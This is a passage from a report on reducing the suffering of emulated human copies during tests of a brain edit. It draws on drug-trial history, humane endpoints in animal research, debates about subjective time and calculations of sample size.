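The company Bexorg now uses BrainEx to test drugs on donated human brains. *Neither alive nor dead*, by the neuroscientist Pierre-Marie Lledo, says that Bexorg keeps each brain going for 24 hours under a powerful anaesthetic while sensors record a drug's effects, then slices the brain for further study. Bexorg had used more than 700 human brains by mid-2026, according to OKDIARIO's *In the U.S., scientists are keeping human brains “alive” outside the body*. The drug company Biohaven has used 130 of them, but Futurism's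 *Dead or Alive?* notes that Bexorg has published no papers on its human-brain work.

Lledo points out that keeping these brains silent prevents researchers from predicting whether a drug is likely to cause epileptic seizures. Suppressing neurons' activity probably also changes blood flow. He thinks the method particularly suits degenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's, where much of the damage can be studied in silent tissue. Bexorg may later turn to psychiatric disorders, and it hopes to keep brains going for up to two weeks. Researchers could use a silent brain to test whether an antidepressant reaches its target and changes the cells there, but not whether it relieves depression, however long the company kept the brain going.

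Bexorg also says its process can never restore consciousness. Observing brains kept under an anaesthetic isn't enough to establish this, but the damage from hours without oxygen is another reason to believe it.

A Chinese team has gone further towards reviving electrical activity. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* reports experiments on the isolated brains of 27 minipigs, which the researchers supplied with a fluid based on whole blood, in some cases with a liver connected to the same circuit. A 2026 review, *The Applications and Future Prospects of Organ Medicine*, says that such combined perfusion "even restored signs of consciousness", a much bolder claim than the one in the original paper's title. Electrical activity in the cortex also occurs in dreamless sleep and during seizures, so its return does not show that a brain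 is aware. The work also does not show what the Yale brains would have done without blockers, because the fluid was different.

### Silencing a mind without sparing it

A flat brain recording is reassuring because scientists have good reason to think that awareness depends on the activity being recorded. A person's silence is much less reassuring, because some drugs used in surgery paralyse the muscles but leave the brain awake and able to feel pain. An animal given only such a drug could not struggle or cry out during surgery, and would look as calm as an anaesthetized one. Article 14 of the European Directive therefore prohibits drugs that stop an animal from showing pain unless it also receives adequate anaesthesia or pain relief.

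An engineer could do the same to an emulation by disconnecting its voice and face, or by deleting complaints from the log. It could also happen by accident if engineers adjust a dampener until copies stop reporting distress. They might end up with a setting that relieves the distress or one that only prevents copies from reporting it, and both would produce the same questionnaire scores.

Silencing complaints would usually increase suffering, because testers could no longer respond to them. Suppose 20 variants become severely distressed with 30 subjective days left to run, and the humane endpoint is a complaint of severe distress. If testers end each run within two days of the complaint, the variants endure at most 40 days of severe distress in total, compared with 600 if they can't complain. Testers would also lose the mood reports they ran the test to collect. Paralysis keeps an animal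 still for a surgeon or an electrode, but emulations don't need to be kept still, because a virtual body can thrash about without disturbing the recording.

Emulation gives testers a way to check whether a measure relieves suffering or only stops a copy from showing it. They could start two copies from one snapshot, apply the measure to one, expose both to the same mildly unpleasant event, and compare their brain activity before it reaches the regions that control speech and movement. If this activity is identical in the first moments, the measure has only suppressed the outward signs of suffering. The comparison has to be quick, because discovering that it can't speak will soon change a copy's brain activity. A difference would not prove that the measure brings relief, since the measure might only have made the copy confused or forgetful, but testers could then question the copy while it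 could still speak.

Bischoff and colleagues recommend getting animals used to people to lower their distress. This also makes signs of pain easier to see, because subtle changes in behaviour are likely to be more apparent in animals that are friendly with the staff. An emulated person who trusts the testers may likewise be quicker to tell them that something is wrong.

### A filter that can only reject

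It is worth testing edits on anaesthetized and partial emulations before waking any copy, because these tests can remove some bad edits while causing little or no suffering. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate edits, of which 20 would make the software unstable or cause seizures, and these tests catch 15 of the 20. That spares 15 groups of waking copies from a crash or a seizure. The laboratory may also reject a few good edits, for instance because an isolated patch of brain has seizures that the whole brain would have prevented. Repeating the test on a larger part of the brain could reduce such mistakes. An unusual response to stimulation is a weaker reason to reject an edit than a seizure is, since the same variant might respond normally when awake.

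We learn much less about an edit when it passes these tests than when it fails them. If one edit in ten makes people more willing to harm strangers, independently of whether it causes instability or seizures, then about one in ten of the 85 remaining edits will do so too. The memory edit could easily be among them. It might be numerically stable, cause no seizures and keep dopamine in the patch for longer, as its designers intended, and still, after several weeks of waking life, change how people treat strangers.

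## Shortening runs

If the laboratory doesn't dampen mood in the runs that measure how copies treat strangers, it can still limit the distress by ending those runs sooner. A variant that is miserable throughout suffers for a third as long in a two-week run as in a six-week one. But testers who stop after two weeks won't see a change that takes six weeks to develop.

### Subjective time and fast hardware

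Running an emulation faster finishes the test sooner without shortening it for the emulation. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain and is sentenced to four years in prison should serve four years by the clock, which might be millennia for the prisoner, or four subjective years, which might be over in days. They propose that subjective duration is what counts wherever the length of an experience matters morally, but they don't argue for this principle. If they are right, six subjective weeks of low mood are just as bad whether the hardware takes six weeks or an hour. Faster hardware shortens only the testers' wait, and it gives them less time to help. At a thousand times normal speed, a distressed variant would suffer for almost seven days while an engineer took ten minutes to answer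 an alarm, so the software would have to pause the run automatically.

Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, denies that the subjective length of a pain in itself affects how bad the pain is. He considers two accounts of what it means for time to feel slow. One is that a person's thoughts race compared with outside events, which may be why people describe a few seconds of a car accident as lasting minutes. The other is that the brain divides each second into more separate moments of perception. He thinks each may be correct for some cases, but he sees no reason why either should make a pain worse.

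Many people disagree with Mogensen because of a thought experiment in which engineers replay one woman's whole life as software at different speeds. Her experiences are the same each time and she can't tell how fast the hardware is running, so each life seems to go equally well for her. Mogensen replies with a mind that has almost no memory and feels one constant pain, for either one second or two. It couldn't tell from any single moment which case it was in, yet two seconds of pain seem worse than one. The two thought experiments aren't quite parallel, because a mind that hurts for two seconds at normal speed presumably does twice as much processing as one that hurts for one second, whereas the fast replay of the woman's life does the same processing as the slow one. A commenter on Mogensen's forum post *Welfare and felt duration* makes the original case harder to dismiss by replacing the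 software with two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one of them twice as fast and for half as long.

If Mogensen is right, fast hardware would be an ideal mitigation. The copy would live through the same six weeks and produce the same data, but its distress would count as one hour's worth instead of 1,008. If he is wrong, running the copy faster would not reduce its suffering. A tester who is 90 percent sure that Mogensen is right should still expect about 102 hours' worth of distress, so it would be reckless to treat speed as a substitute for a shorter run. On either view, fewer subjective weeks at the same speed mean less suffering.

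### Compulsive gambling on Parkinson's drugs

How long a run must be depends on how late a harmful change can begin, and drugs for Parkinson's disease show that it can begin very late. The disease gradually lowers dopamine in the brain. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors (American Academy of Neurology, 2018). Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

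American regulators approved two of the main agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole, in 1997. In 2003 Driver-Dunckley and colleagues searched one clinic's records of 1,884 patients with Parkinson's disease and found nine pathological gamblers, nearly all on pramipexole. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, most of the evidence before 2010 consisted of case reports and small samples. In 2010 Weintraub and colleagues published a much larger study, supported by a manufacturer. They randomly selected 3,090 patients with scheduled visits to specialist clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about four disorders.

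MDedge reported their main results from an earlier conference. Seventeen percent of patients on agonists had at least one of the disorders at the time, compared with 7 percent of the others. For pathological gambling alone, the rates were 3.5 and 1.6 percent. Both are several times the clinic's recorded rate of about 0.5 percent, probably in part because the interviewers asked everybody.

These figures are prevalences, the share of patients who had a disorder on the day of the interview. They leave out people who had recovered and people whose disorder had yet to begin. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 French patients with annual examinations. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* reports that prevalence rose from 19.7 percent at the start to 32.8 percent over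 five years. Of the 306 patients who began without a disorder, 94 (31 percent) developed one. Many of the 306 had not yet completed five years, and after allowing for this Corvol and colleagues estimated a five-year cumulative incidence of about 46 percent. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson’s patients taking dopamine agonists* puts the five-year figure at 51.5 percent for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 percent for people who never had.

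Neither team assigned patients to drugs at random, so some of the gap may reflect which patients get which drugs. Medical Xpress' *Half of those on Parkinson's drugs may develop impulse control problems* (2018) points out that younger patients are more likely both to receive agonists and to have these disorders. But the risk rose with dose and length of treatment, levodopa showed no strong association, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. The patients' age can't easily explain all of that.

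Many of the trials that led to approval lasted about six months, too short to catch most cases. Bastiaens and colleagues (2013) followed 46 patients on agonists and found that disorders began between 3 months and 9.5 years after the first dose, with a median of 23 months. But short trials can't be the whole explanation. If half of all users eventually develop a disorder and their delays follow an exponential curve with that median, about 8 percent of users will develop one within six months, or about 12 people in a trial that gave the drug to 150.

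The trials probably included such people, but few researchers would have thought to ask about gambling in a study of movement. Patients may be ashamed of it, or see no connection with a tablet for stiffness and tremor. A doctor who heard about one gambler could reasonably have blamed chance, since some patients develop these disorders without ever taking an agonist. Even now, estimates vary with the method and the patients. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, used one item of a standard rating scale and found problems in 15.4 percent of agonist users and 6.9 percent of non-users in Luxembourg. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, say that up to 40 percent of patients are affected.

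The memory edit also acts through dopamine, so its testers should look for compulsive gambling. The patients' rates may not apply to the volunteer, who is healthy, because the patients' disease damages the dopamine system, but a long delay could still apply. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025) summarizes a workshop talk whose speaker stressed that the brain processes behind experience operate on timescales from milliseconds to years. An accurate emulation would reproduce the slow processes too, and a week of testing would barely start them.

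### Many short runs or a few long ones

Testers might hope to make up for short runs by starting more of them. The following calculation is original and uses invented figures. Suppose the edit eventually makes a variant willing to harm strangers in a fifth of runs, depending on what happens to it. In those runs the delay is exponential: the change has the same chance of starting in each week if it has not started already. The median delay is 12 weeks. The probability p that testers see the change in a run of t weeks is then

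p = 0.2 × (1 − 2^(−t/12))

If each run has probability p of showing the change, all n runs will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who want a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case need enough copies to bring this down to 5 percent. In two-week runs p is 2.2 percent, so they need 136 copies, which live through a total of 272 weeks. In 12-week runs p is 10 percent, so they need 29 copies, which live through 348 weeks. The last two columns of the table cover the case where the change can't begin before week 8 and the exponential delay starts only then.

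| Length of each run | Copies, onset at any time | Total weeks | Copies, no onset before week 8 | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 136 | 272 | Never detected | |
| 6 weeks | 50 | 300 | Never detected | |
| 12 weeks | 29 | 348 | 72 | 864 |
| 20 weeks | 21 | 420 | 29 | 580 |

When the change can begin at any time, short runs use fewer weeks in total. The longer a run goes well, the more likely it is to be one of the four-fifths that never go wrong, so its later weeks are less informative. If every run would eventually go wrong, about 52 weeks would be enough whether 26 copies lived two weeks each or one copy lived a year.

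Short runs have a further advantage if the distress begins with the change. The 136 two-week runs would include a total of about 3 weeks of life after the change, because most of the affected runs end soon after the change starts. The 29 longer runs would include about 19 weeks. But the laboratory would have to end or store 136 copies instead of 29, which matters if ending a copy's run is a harm.

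Two-week runs don't help if the change can't begin before week 8, because they never reveal it, whether the laboratory starts 136 of them or a million. Twelve-week runs do reveal it, but nothing can happen in the first two-thirds of each run. Runs of 20 weeks need 29 copies and 580 weeks in total, which is close to the minimum for this case. Saving each copy after two weeks and resuming it later doesn't reduce the number of weeks, because the copy still has to live through all of them.

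Many short runs can therefore replace a few long ones only if the change can begin at any time. Testers won't know whether this is true of a new edit. If 136 two-week runs all go well, they can be fairly confident that no more than about 2 percent of two-week runs go wrong, but they will have learned nothing about week 9. They need some runs as long as the longest delay they think plausible. Testers with fast hardware can't justify skipping these to save time, because 20 subjective weeks at a thousand times normal speed take less than three and a half hours.

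One callous copy would also not prove that the edit caused the callousness. Unedited copies may turn callous too, just as some patients develop a gambling problem without taking a dopamine agonist. Testers would have to compare the rates in edited and unedited copies, which takes more copies than finding a first case.

### When an early sign can replace a later outcome

Even in a long run, testers can limit how long a variant suffers by choosing a humane endpoint and stopping any run that reaches it. For example, they might stop a run when a variant has rated its mood as very low for three days in a row. This kind of endpoint applies to one copy at a time, unlike the statistical rules for stopping a whole trial.

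Laboratories that test rabies vaccines have used humane endpoints for years. In the standard test, they vaccinate mice and later inject live rabies virus into their brains. Stokes, McFarland and colleagues (2012), in *Report on the international workshop on alternative methods*, say that each test takes at least 120 mice and that about half of them experience significant unrelieved pain and distress. Poorly protected mice develop partial or full paralysis or convulsions six to nine days after the injection. These signs accurately predict death. American and European regulators therefore let laboratories kill a mouse once it shows them and count it as a death, so the laboratories still learn whether the vaccine worked.

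Paralysis is a good substitute for death in this test because it is a late stage of the same disease, and a vaccine has no obvious way to prevent the death without preventing the paralysis. Pain relief should also leave the paralysis and convulsions unchanged, because they are caused by damage to the nervous system, though some participants in the workshop feared that painkillers would hide the signs. Testers of emulations should likewise look for signs that remain visible when suffering is treated. For example, they can't use low mood as a warning sign in a copy whose mood they are holding level.

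A subject's appearance is often a poor guide to what will happen to it. Gavin and Satchell had noticed that mice with a severe bacterial infection could look close to death without being about to die. For *Surface hypothermia predicts murine mortality in the intragastric Vibrio vulnificus infection model* (2017), they infected 40 mice, measured the temperature of their bellies every two hours for the first day, and let the infection run its course. Nineteen died. The temperature fell to 23.5°C or below in 13 of those 19 but in only one of the 21 survivors. Killing the mice at that temperature would have spared most of the dying ones an average of ten hours of illness and hardly changed the count of deaths. The study was small, and Gavin and Satchell chose the cutoff after seeing the results, so it may work less well in another laboratory.

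A larger share of the same sign's alarms would also be false if the bad outcome were rarer. Almost half of the infected mice died, so 13 of the 14 alarms were correct. If testers had an equally accurate warning sign for willingness to harm strangers, and one variant in ten became willing, only about 61 percent of alarms would be correct. A laboratory that counted every alarm as a case would overestimate the edit's harm. A false alarm would be easier to correct than in mice, because testers could pause and save the variant, then resume the run if they later had reason to doubt the sign.

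An early sign can predict death and still be a bad substitute for measuring it, as a notorious case in medicine shows. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by giving one of the drugs or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats.

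A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. The formula for an edit's total effect, c + ab, shows how a surrogate can fail. Let a be the drug's effect on extra beats, b the effect of extra beats on the risk of death, and c the drug's effect on that risk in other ways. The surrogate captures only ab. If extra beats are harmful and the drug removes them, ab is favourable, but a harmful c could outweigh it. If extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, b is close to zero and removing them would achieve nothing. In both cases, patients with more extra beats would have been the most likely to die, which is why the surrogate seemed convincing.

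For the memory edit, a fall in mood at week 3 might be a valid surrogate for willingness to harm at week 10 if the edit changes judgement only by lowering mood. If the edit also directly weakens concern for strangers, a variant could become dangerous with no fall in mood to warn testers. Testers would therefore have to show, across several edits, that those which don't affect mood don't affect later choices either. Showing that gloomy copies usually choose more harshly would not be enough. Some copies would have to live through the later weeks, much as Gavin and Satchell had to let mice die to find a temperature that predicted death. Once established, the surrogate could spare many other copies those weeks, but only in tests of edits that work in a similar way.

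Even when the early sign isn't a valid surrogate, testers can use it as a humane endpoint. A variant's severe distress is reason enough to stop its run, whether or not it would later have harmed anyone. But testers shouldn't record a variant as safe just because it stays cheerful until week 3.

### What stopping early leaves unknown

Stopping each run at the first bad sign can show that an edit causes harm, and roughly how often and how soon, but not how severe the harm would have become. Gavin and Satchell found the same limit in their mice. They recommend the temperature endpoint for comparing how many mice live or die, but not for studying how long infected mice survive, because some died soon after reaching the cutoff and others lived for many hours.

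Stopping a run early also hides how long the harm would have lasted. Two edits might each lower mood in a fifth of variants during the fourth week. With the first, mood recovers by the sixth week as the variant adapts. With the second, it keeps falling until the variant can no longer work. If the laboratory ends every run after three bad days, its records for the two edits will be the same. Many people would accept a bad fortnight in return for a permanently better memory, but hardly anyone would accept the second edit, and the test can't show them which one they are being offered.

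Testers could also end the distress by removing the edit and letting the copy live on. This would show whether the harm outlasts its cause, which prospective users would want to know. Medical Xpress reports that Corvol and colleagues followed 30 patients with impulse control disorders who had stopped taking agonists, and that half no longer had the problem after a year. The study was small and had no comparison group, so some patients might have recovered anyway, but it suggests that people recover slowly, and not always fully, once the cause is removed. If a copy took as long to recover, removing the edit would spare it less suffering than the testers had hoped.

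Stopping too soon can also increase the number of subjects. *Body Temperature Drop as a Humane Endpoint in Snake Venom-Lethality Neutralization Tests* proposes killing mice whose temperature has fallen by more than 6°C within three hours of an injection of venom and antivenom. It also warns that stopping prematurely may leave the data incomplete, so that the test has to be repeated with more animals. A laboratory that stopped all 29 of its 20-week runs at the first low mood might need a second set of copies to find out whether the mood would have lifted. It would do better to decide before the first run how much it needs to know about severity and recovery, and to let only the number of variants needed to learn that continue past the warning.

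## Gentle surroundings and hardy volunteers

Testers could keep even a run long enough to reveal a slow change from being miserable by giving the copies comfortable homes, light work and friendly colleagues, or by copying only volunteers with stable, cheerful temperaments. Neither measure alters the emulation's brain, so neither has the side effects of a dampener, but both can hide some of the same harms. In the earlier example, the edit raised willingness to harm by 5 points in the unpleasant office but by only 2 points in calm copies. Testers would also measure a 2-point rise in a pleasant office, and might do so with a volunteer whom nothing upsets.

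### Copying only cheerful people

The weight-loss drug rimonabant went on sale after trials in unusually hardy people. It blocks a receptor that helps to regulate appetite and reward in the brain, and the European Union authorized it in June 2006 under the name Acomplia. In 2007 Christensen and colleagues pooled four trials with 4,105 participants. After a year, people on the drug had lost 4.7 kilograms more than people on placebo. They were also about 2.5 times as likely to stop treatment because of a depressive disorder, or one additional case for every 49 people treated. The trials had excluded people with depressed mood, and NEJM Clinician describes the participants as having no history of mental illness. The drug's future users were more vulnerable, because depression is common among overweight and obese people, as a commentator pointed out in HealthDay's *Diet Drug Rimonabant Tied to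 Depression, Anxiety*.

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment Report for Acomplia* (2009), reports of depressive disorders rose from 13 per 10,000 patients in the first year of sales to 24 in the following six months. In a later trial, 43.4 percent of patients on the drug, rimonabant, had psychiatric side effects, compared with 28.4 percent on placebo. In October 2008 the agency recommended suspending the drug, and it is no longer authorized. A much larger heart trial, *Rimonabant for prevention of cardiovascular events*, stopped early because regulators in three countries were worried about suicides. Serious psychiatric side effects occurred in 2.5 percent of patients on the drug and 1.3 percent of those on placebo.

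Christensen and colleagues found the harm in data from the original trials. The European Medicines Agency put the increase in psychiatric risk at 1.5 to 2 times and thought this ratio might not have changed since approval. But the same ratio means more additional cases among people who start with a higher risk. Suppose an edit doubles everybody's risk of depression. If the risk rises from 4 to 8 percent among hardy people and from 20 to 40 percent among vulnerable people, the edit causes 4 additional cases per 100 hardy users and 20 per 100 vulnerable ones.

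With these invented figures, choosing hardy volunteers may not reduce suffering in the test. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 8 percent in hardy volunteers, testers need about 550 edited copies and as many unedited ones, of which about 66 in all become depressed. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent in vulnerable volunteers, they need only 79 of each, and about 47 become depressed. A laboratory that ran 79 of each from hardy volunteers would have only nine or ten cases, but it would detect the harm less than one time in five. These results assume that the edit doubles everyone's risk. If it added 4 percentage points to everyone's risk instead, hardy volunteers would be the better choice, because a test on vulnerable ones would need about 1,680 copies in each group.

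Copying makes it easy to overlook how few people a test has covered. Running more copies of one cheerful volunteer gives a more precise answer about that volunteer but no information about anyone else, so even a thousand copies sample only one temperament.

The seller might try to deal with this by offering the edit only to cheerful people. A similar restriction did not work well for the obesity drug rimonabant. Regulators told doctors not to prescribe it to people with major depression or people taking antidepressants, but 6 to 20 percent of its users were still taking antidepressants. Some patients became depressed without any obvious risk factor apart from obesity. The regulators concluded that nobody could reliably identify the patients at highest risk. Careful selection therefore would not guarantee that the copies in a test stayed well either.

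### A trial that recruited vulnerable people

Researchers testing two drugs that help people stop smoking, varenicline and bupropion, took the opposite approach. After reports of suicidal and aggressive behaviour in users, American regulators required the manufacturers to run a large safety trial. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of this trial, known as EAGLES. It enrolled 8,144 smokers, 4,116 of whom had a current or past psychiatric disorder, most often depression or bipolar disorder. Each person received one of the two drugs, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks. The table gives the share who had a moderate or severe psychiatric side effect.

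| Treatment | Smokers without a psychiatric disorder | Smokers with a psychiatric disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Bupropion | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Nicotine patch | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Placebo | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Anthenelli and colleagues found no significant increase from either drug. This is good evidence against a large risk, but among the smokers with a disorder the data are compatible with up to 3.6 additional cases per 100 people on varenicline and 3.8 on bupropion. Varenicline was associated with fewer cases than placebo in smokers without a disorder but more in smokers with one, so a trial of healthy smokers alone would have made it look mildly protective. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance would produce so large a contrast about one time in 70, but this understates the role of chance if varenicline is singled out afterwards as the more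 striking of the two drugs.

The conclusion also depends on which side effects researchers count. The review *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* included psychiatric side effects of any severity and concluded that bupropion does increase them, even though more than 95 percent of its data on this point came from EAGLES. Testers of an edit could likewise record mood on a fine scale instead of counting cases of depression. Even a hardy copy may then show a small drop that would push a gloomier person into illness.

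EAGLES accepted psychiatric patients only if they had been stable for six months, and it excluded people at high risk of suicide. So it doesn't show what the drugs do to someone in a crisis, but it shows that researchers can study vulnerable people without recruiting the most fragile. Smokers with psychiatric disorders also stood to benefit greatly from quitting smoking, and the drugs helped them about as much as they helped other smokers. If a laboratory copies only cheerful people, gloomier people will have to choose between an edit that nobody has tested on anyone like them and no edit.

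### Comfortable cages

Animal researchers have long worried that making cages more interesting would make results less reliable. Mice might use the new objects in different ways and become less alike, so experiments would need more mice. In *Cage enrichment and mouse behaviour*, Wolfer, Litvin, Morf and their colleagues (2004) tested this directly with 432 female mice from two inbred strains and a cross between them. Half lived in small bare cages and half in large ones with shelters, tunnels, branches and regular new objects. Three laboratories each ran the experiment three times. At ten weeks old, the mice took four standard behavioural tests, such as finding a hidden platform in a pool.

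The enriched mice explored more and were less anxious. Yet they varied no more than the mice in bare cages, except on one measure, and results were equally consistent across laboratories in both conditions. Würbel (2005) explains in *Environmental enrichment does not disrupt standardization* that the better cages did not make the tests worse at detecting differences between strains. Comparing strains is close to testing an edit, because strains differ in their genes much as a variant and its twin differ in their settings.

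Wolfer and colleagues left open whether male mice would fight over the new objects. *Laboratory mouse housing conditions can be improved using common environmental enrichment* (André, Gau and colleagues, 2018) studied both sexes and compared bare cages with cages that had nesting material, with or without a shelter. These comforts changed the average of 69 of 161 measurements in one strain and 88 of 160 in the other, but had no consistent effect on variability. The mouse's sex affected more of the averages than the comforts did.

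As in the stroke studies, keeping all the animals in the same housing cancels its effect on the average but not its effect on what a treatment does. André and colleagues studied ordinary mice with no treatment, so they could not test for the second effect. They cite an experiment by Macri and colleagues in which housing influenced whether a compound appeared to act like cannabis. *The Contribution of Environmental Enrichment to Phenotypic Variation in Mice and Rats* (Kentner, Speno and colleagues, 2021) reports that even modest enrichment lessens the effects of the injuries and stresses that researchers use to produce models of disease. If the memory edit works like one of those stresses, a good home and loyal friends could protect every copy from it, and the harm would appear only in users who had neither.

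But a bare cage can distort results too. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* describes how mice kept in ventilated cages without shelters showed signs of chronic cold stress, which altered results such as tumour growth. The review argues that scientists shouldn't treat animals in standard cages as normal. An emulated person alone in an empty room with nothing to do would be just as poor a baseline. Researchers should therefore lose little information by giving copies decent housing, company and interesting work, and may well get better results.

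### Asking instead of exposing

People in comfortable homes still quarrel and grieve. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's developers stage exclusion, betrayal and bereavement because she might face them once she is in use, and at first these hardships can make her abandon her goals. She would have passed a test in pleasant surroundings, and the same could happen with any edit whose effect depends on strain.

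Asking a copy how it would behave under strain is the kindest way to find out, but people are often poor judges of what they would do. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports that Milgram described the situation to 110 people and asked how far they would go, and all of them said they would stop before the strongest shock. In the best-known version of the experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way. The predictions came from different people, and the volunteers were visibly distressed and under pressure from an authority, but this is still a very large gap in willingness to hurt a stranger.

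Strong feeling by itself can change people's answers. In *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein asked a few dozen male students about risky and coercive sex. Those who were sexually aroused while answering said they would be more willing to do such things than those who were calm. The students only answered questions, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done.

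Answers to hypothetical questions can also err in a different direction. For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets gave people a choice between letting five mice receive a painful shock and diverting it to one other mouse. Of the people who faced live mice and a convincing shock machine, 84 percent diverted the shock, while 66 percent of those who only imagined the scene said they would. No mouse received a shock.

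Testers could tolerate such mistakes if edited and unedited copies made them equally, because the comparison between the groups would still be accurate. They can't assume this when the edit may change how a copy behaves in anger. Suppose 5 percent of copies in both groups say, while calm, that they would take revenge on a colleague who cheated them. When a colleague does cheat them, 15 percent of the unedited copies and 35 percent of the edited ones take revenge. The questionnaire would miss this 20-point difference.

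Emulation lets testers measure the error. They could ask one copy what it would do if a colleague took credit for its work, then start another copy from the same snapshot and have a colleague do it. If the answers match the choices in both edited and unedited copies, testers have some reason to trust answers about similar slights, but less reason to trust answers about a death in the family.

### Which hardships a copy has to live through

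Asking questions is probably enough to find out what a copy knows and openly believes, such as whether it approves of revenge. Testing brief emotions like anger and fear requires an actual event, but often a mild one is enough. A rude email may reveal a shorter temper, and an evening of tiredness may reveal worse judgement. A copy can also believe it is choosing whether to hurt someone without anyone being harmed, as with the people who thought they were shocking mice.

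Mild tests work best when the edit's effect grows steadily with the strain. If the edit adds 1 point of willingness to harm after a small insult and 2 points after one twice as bad, testers might expect 5 points after an insult five times as bad. But a copy may keep its temper up to some limit and then lose it completely, and two small insults wouldn't show where that limit is. Testers would therefore need at least some runs near the worst provocation that users commonly meet.

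Prolonged hardships are harder to replace. One lonely afternoon doesn't wear people down as weeks of exclusion do, and a question about grief can't reproduce months of broken sleep. If the edit's users will live through such hardships, the laboratory must either put some copies through them too or leave open how the edit affects people in those conditions. It could avoid staging a bereavement by scanning a volunteer who is already in mourning and agrees to it, much as EAGLES recruited people who already had psychiatric disorders. The testers would not have caused the loss, but every copy would wake up grieving.

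Hardships that few users will face, such as torture, are the easiest to leave out of the tests. The laboratory would then have to warn buyers that it doesn't know how edited minds behave under them, and the experience with rimonabant suggests some would ignore the warning. For an edit meant for protected lives, even ordinary hardships may be irrelevant. The company in Bradley and Saad's story finds that Emma does office work best when she believes she has just returned from a holiday, and it often resets her to productive states. An edit for minds that live like that would need only pleasant test runs.

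The memory edit is for people who will have jobs, families and bad years. Its testers can give every copy a comfortable home and remove misery unrelated to users' lives, but some copies have to experience quarrels, exhaustion and loss. Otherwise the tests would show only that the edit is safe for cheerful people while things are going well.

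## Test designs that lower suffering and keep the information

If some copies have to live through quarrels, exhaustion and loss with their moods intact, testers can still limit how many do so and for how long by choosing which copies to compare, which runs to start first, when to stop the series and when to intervene to relieve suffering. Most of these methods come from drug trials and animal research. The figures for emulations are this report's own calculations from hypothetical cases.

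### Matched copies

In the earlier example, testers needed 63 edited and 63 unedited runs because runs differ for reasons unrelated to the edit, such as one copy having a bad week at work. Testers can remove much of this noise by running copies in pairs. They start both copies from the same snapshot, edit one, and give both the same colleagues, deadlines and moral dilemmas on the same days. A bad week then affects both scores and largely cancels out when the testers subtract one from the other.

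How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between the two scores in a pair, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. The sample-size formula becomes

pairs needed ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (noise/effect)²

For an effect half as large as the noise, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the requirement from 63 runs of each kind to 7 pairs. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples, and an ordinary t-test would need 9 pairs. Total distress among the edited copies still falls from 63 units to between 7 and 9, even though nobody dampens the distress in any run.

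Since exact repetitions add no information, testers should vary the events between pairs but not within them.

Matching also solves a problem that Linssen and Koene raise. They expect that uploading could itself change someone's personality, needs and goals. If testers compared an edited emulation with the volunteer they had scanned, they couldn't tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the upload. Comparing it with an unedited twin avoids this because both have gone through the same upload.

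Matched copies become less alike over time. A variant that remembers a promise its twin forgot will have a different conversation the next day, and after two months the copies may have different friends. If the correlation between their scores falls to 0.5, the laboratory needs 32 pairs, and at 0.2 it needs 51. Matching therefore reduces the required sample most for the memory score, which changes on the first day, and least for slow changes in judgement. Testers could delay the drift by scripting events so that a rude email arrives whatever the copy has done, but the test becomes much less realistic if colleagues never react to what a copy does.

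Testers have other ways to use fewer edited copies once matching stops helping. A comparison of 42 edited runs with 126 unedited ones is as precise as one of 63 with 63. The additional copies don't carry the edit, and the laboratory can reuse their runs when it tests a different edit. A more reliable questionnaire also reduces the number of runs needed. Linssen and Koene mention checking a test's reliability by splitting it into halves and comparing the results. If half the variance in scores comes from having too few dilemmas, doubling the number of dilemmas reduces the unmatched runs needed from 63 of each kind to 48.

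The laboratory learns little from this about other people. Suppose the edit adds 5 points to willingness to harm on average, but the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5. The edit would then reduce willingness to harm in about one person in six. With noise of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9, the laboratory would need about 15 volunteers, with one pair each, to detect the average effect across people.

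### One copy before many

In January 2016 a healthy volunteer in a trial of an experimental drug went into hospital with neurological symptoms after taking it for five days, and died a week later. Five others who had taken the same dose for six days also went into hospital, four of them with similar symptoms. The case helped prompt the European Medicines Agency to revise its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the first trials of a drug in people.

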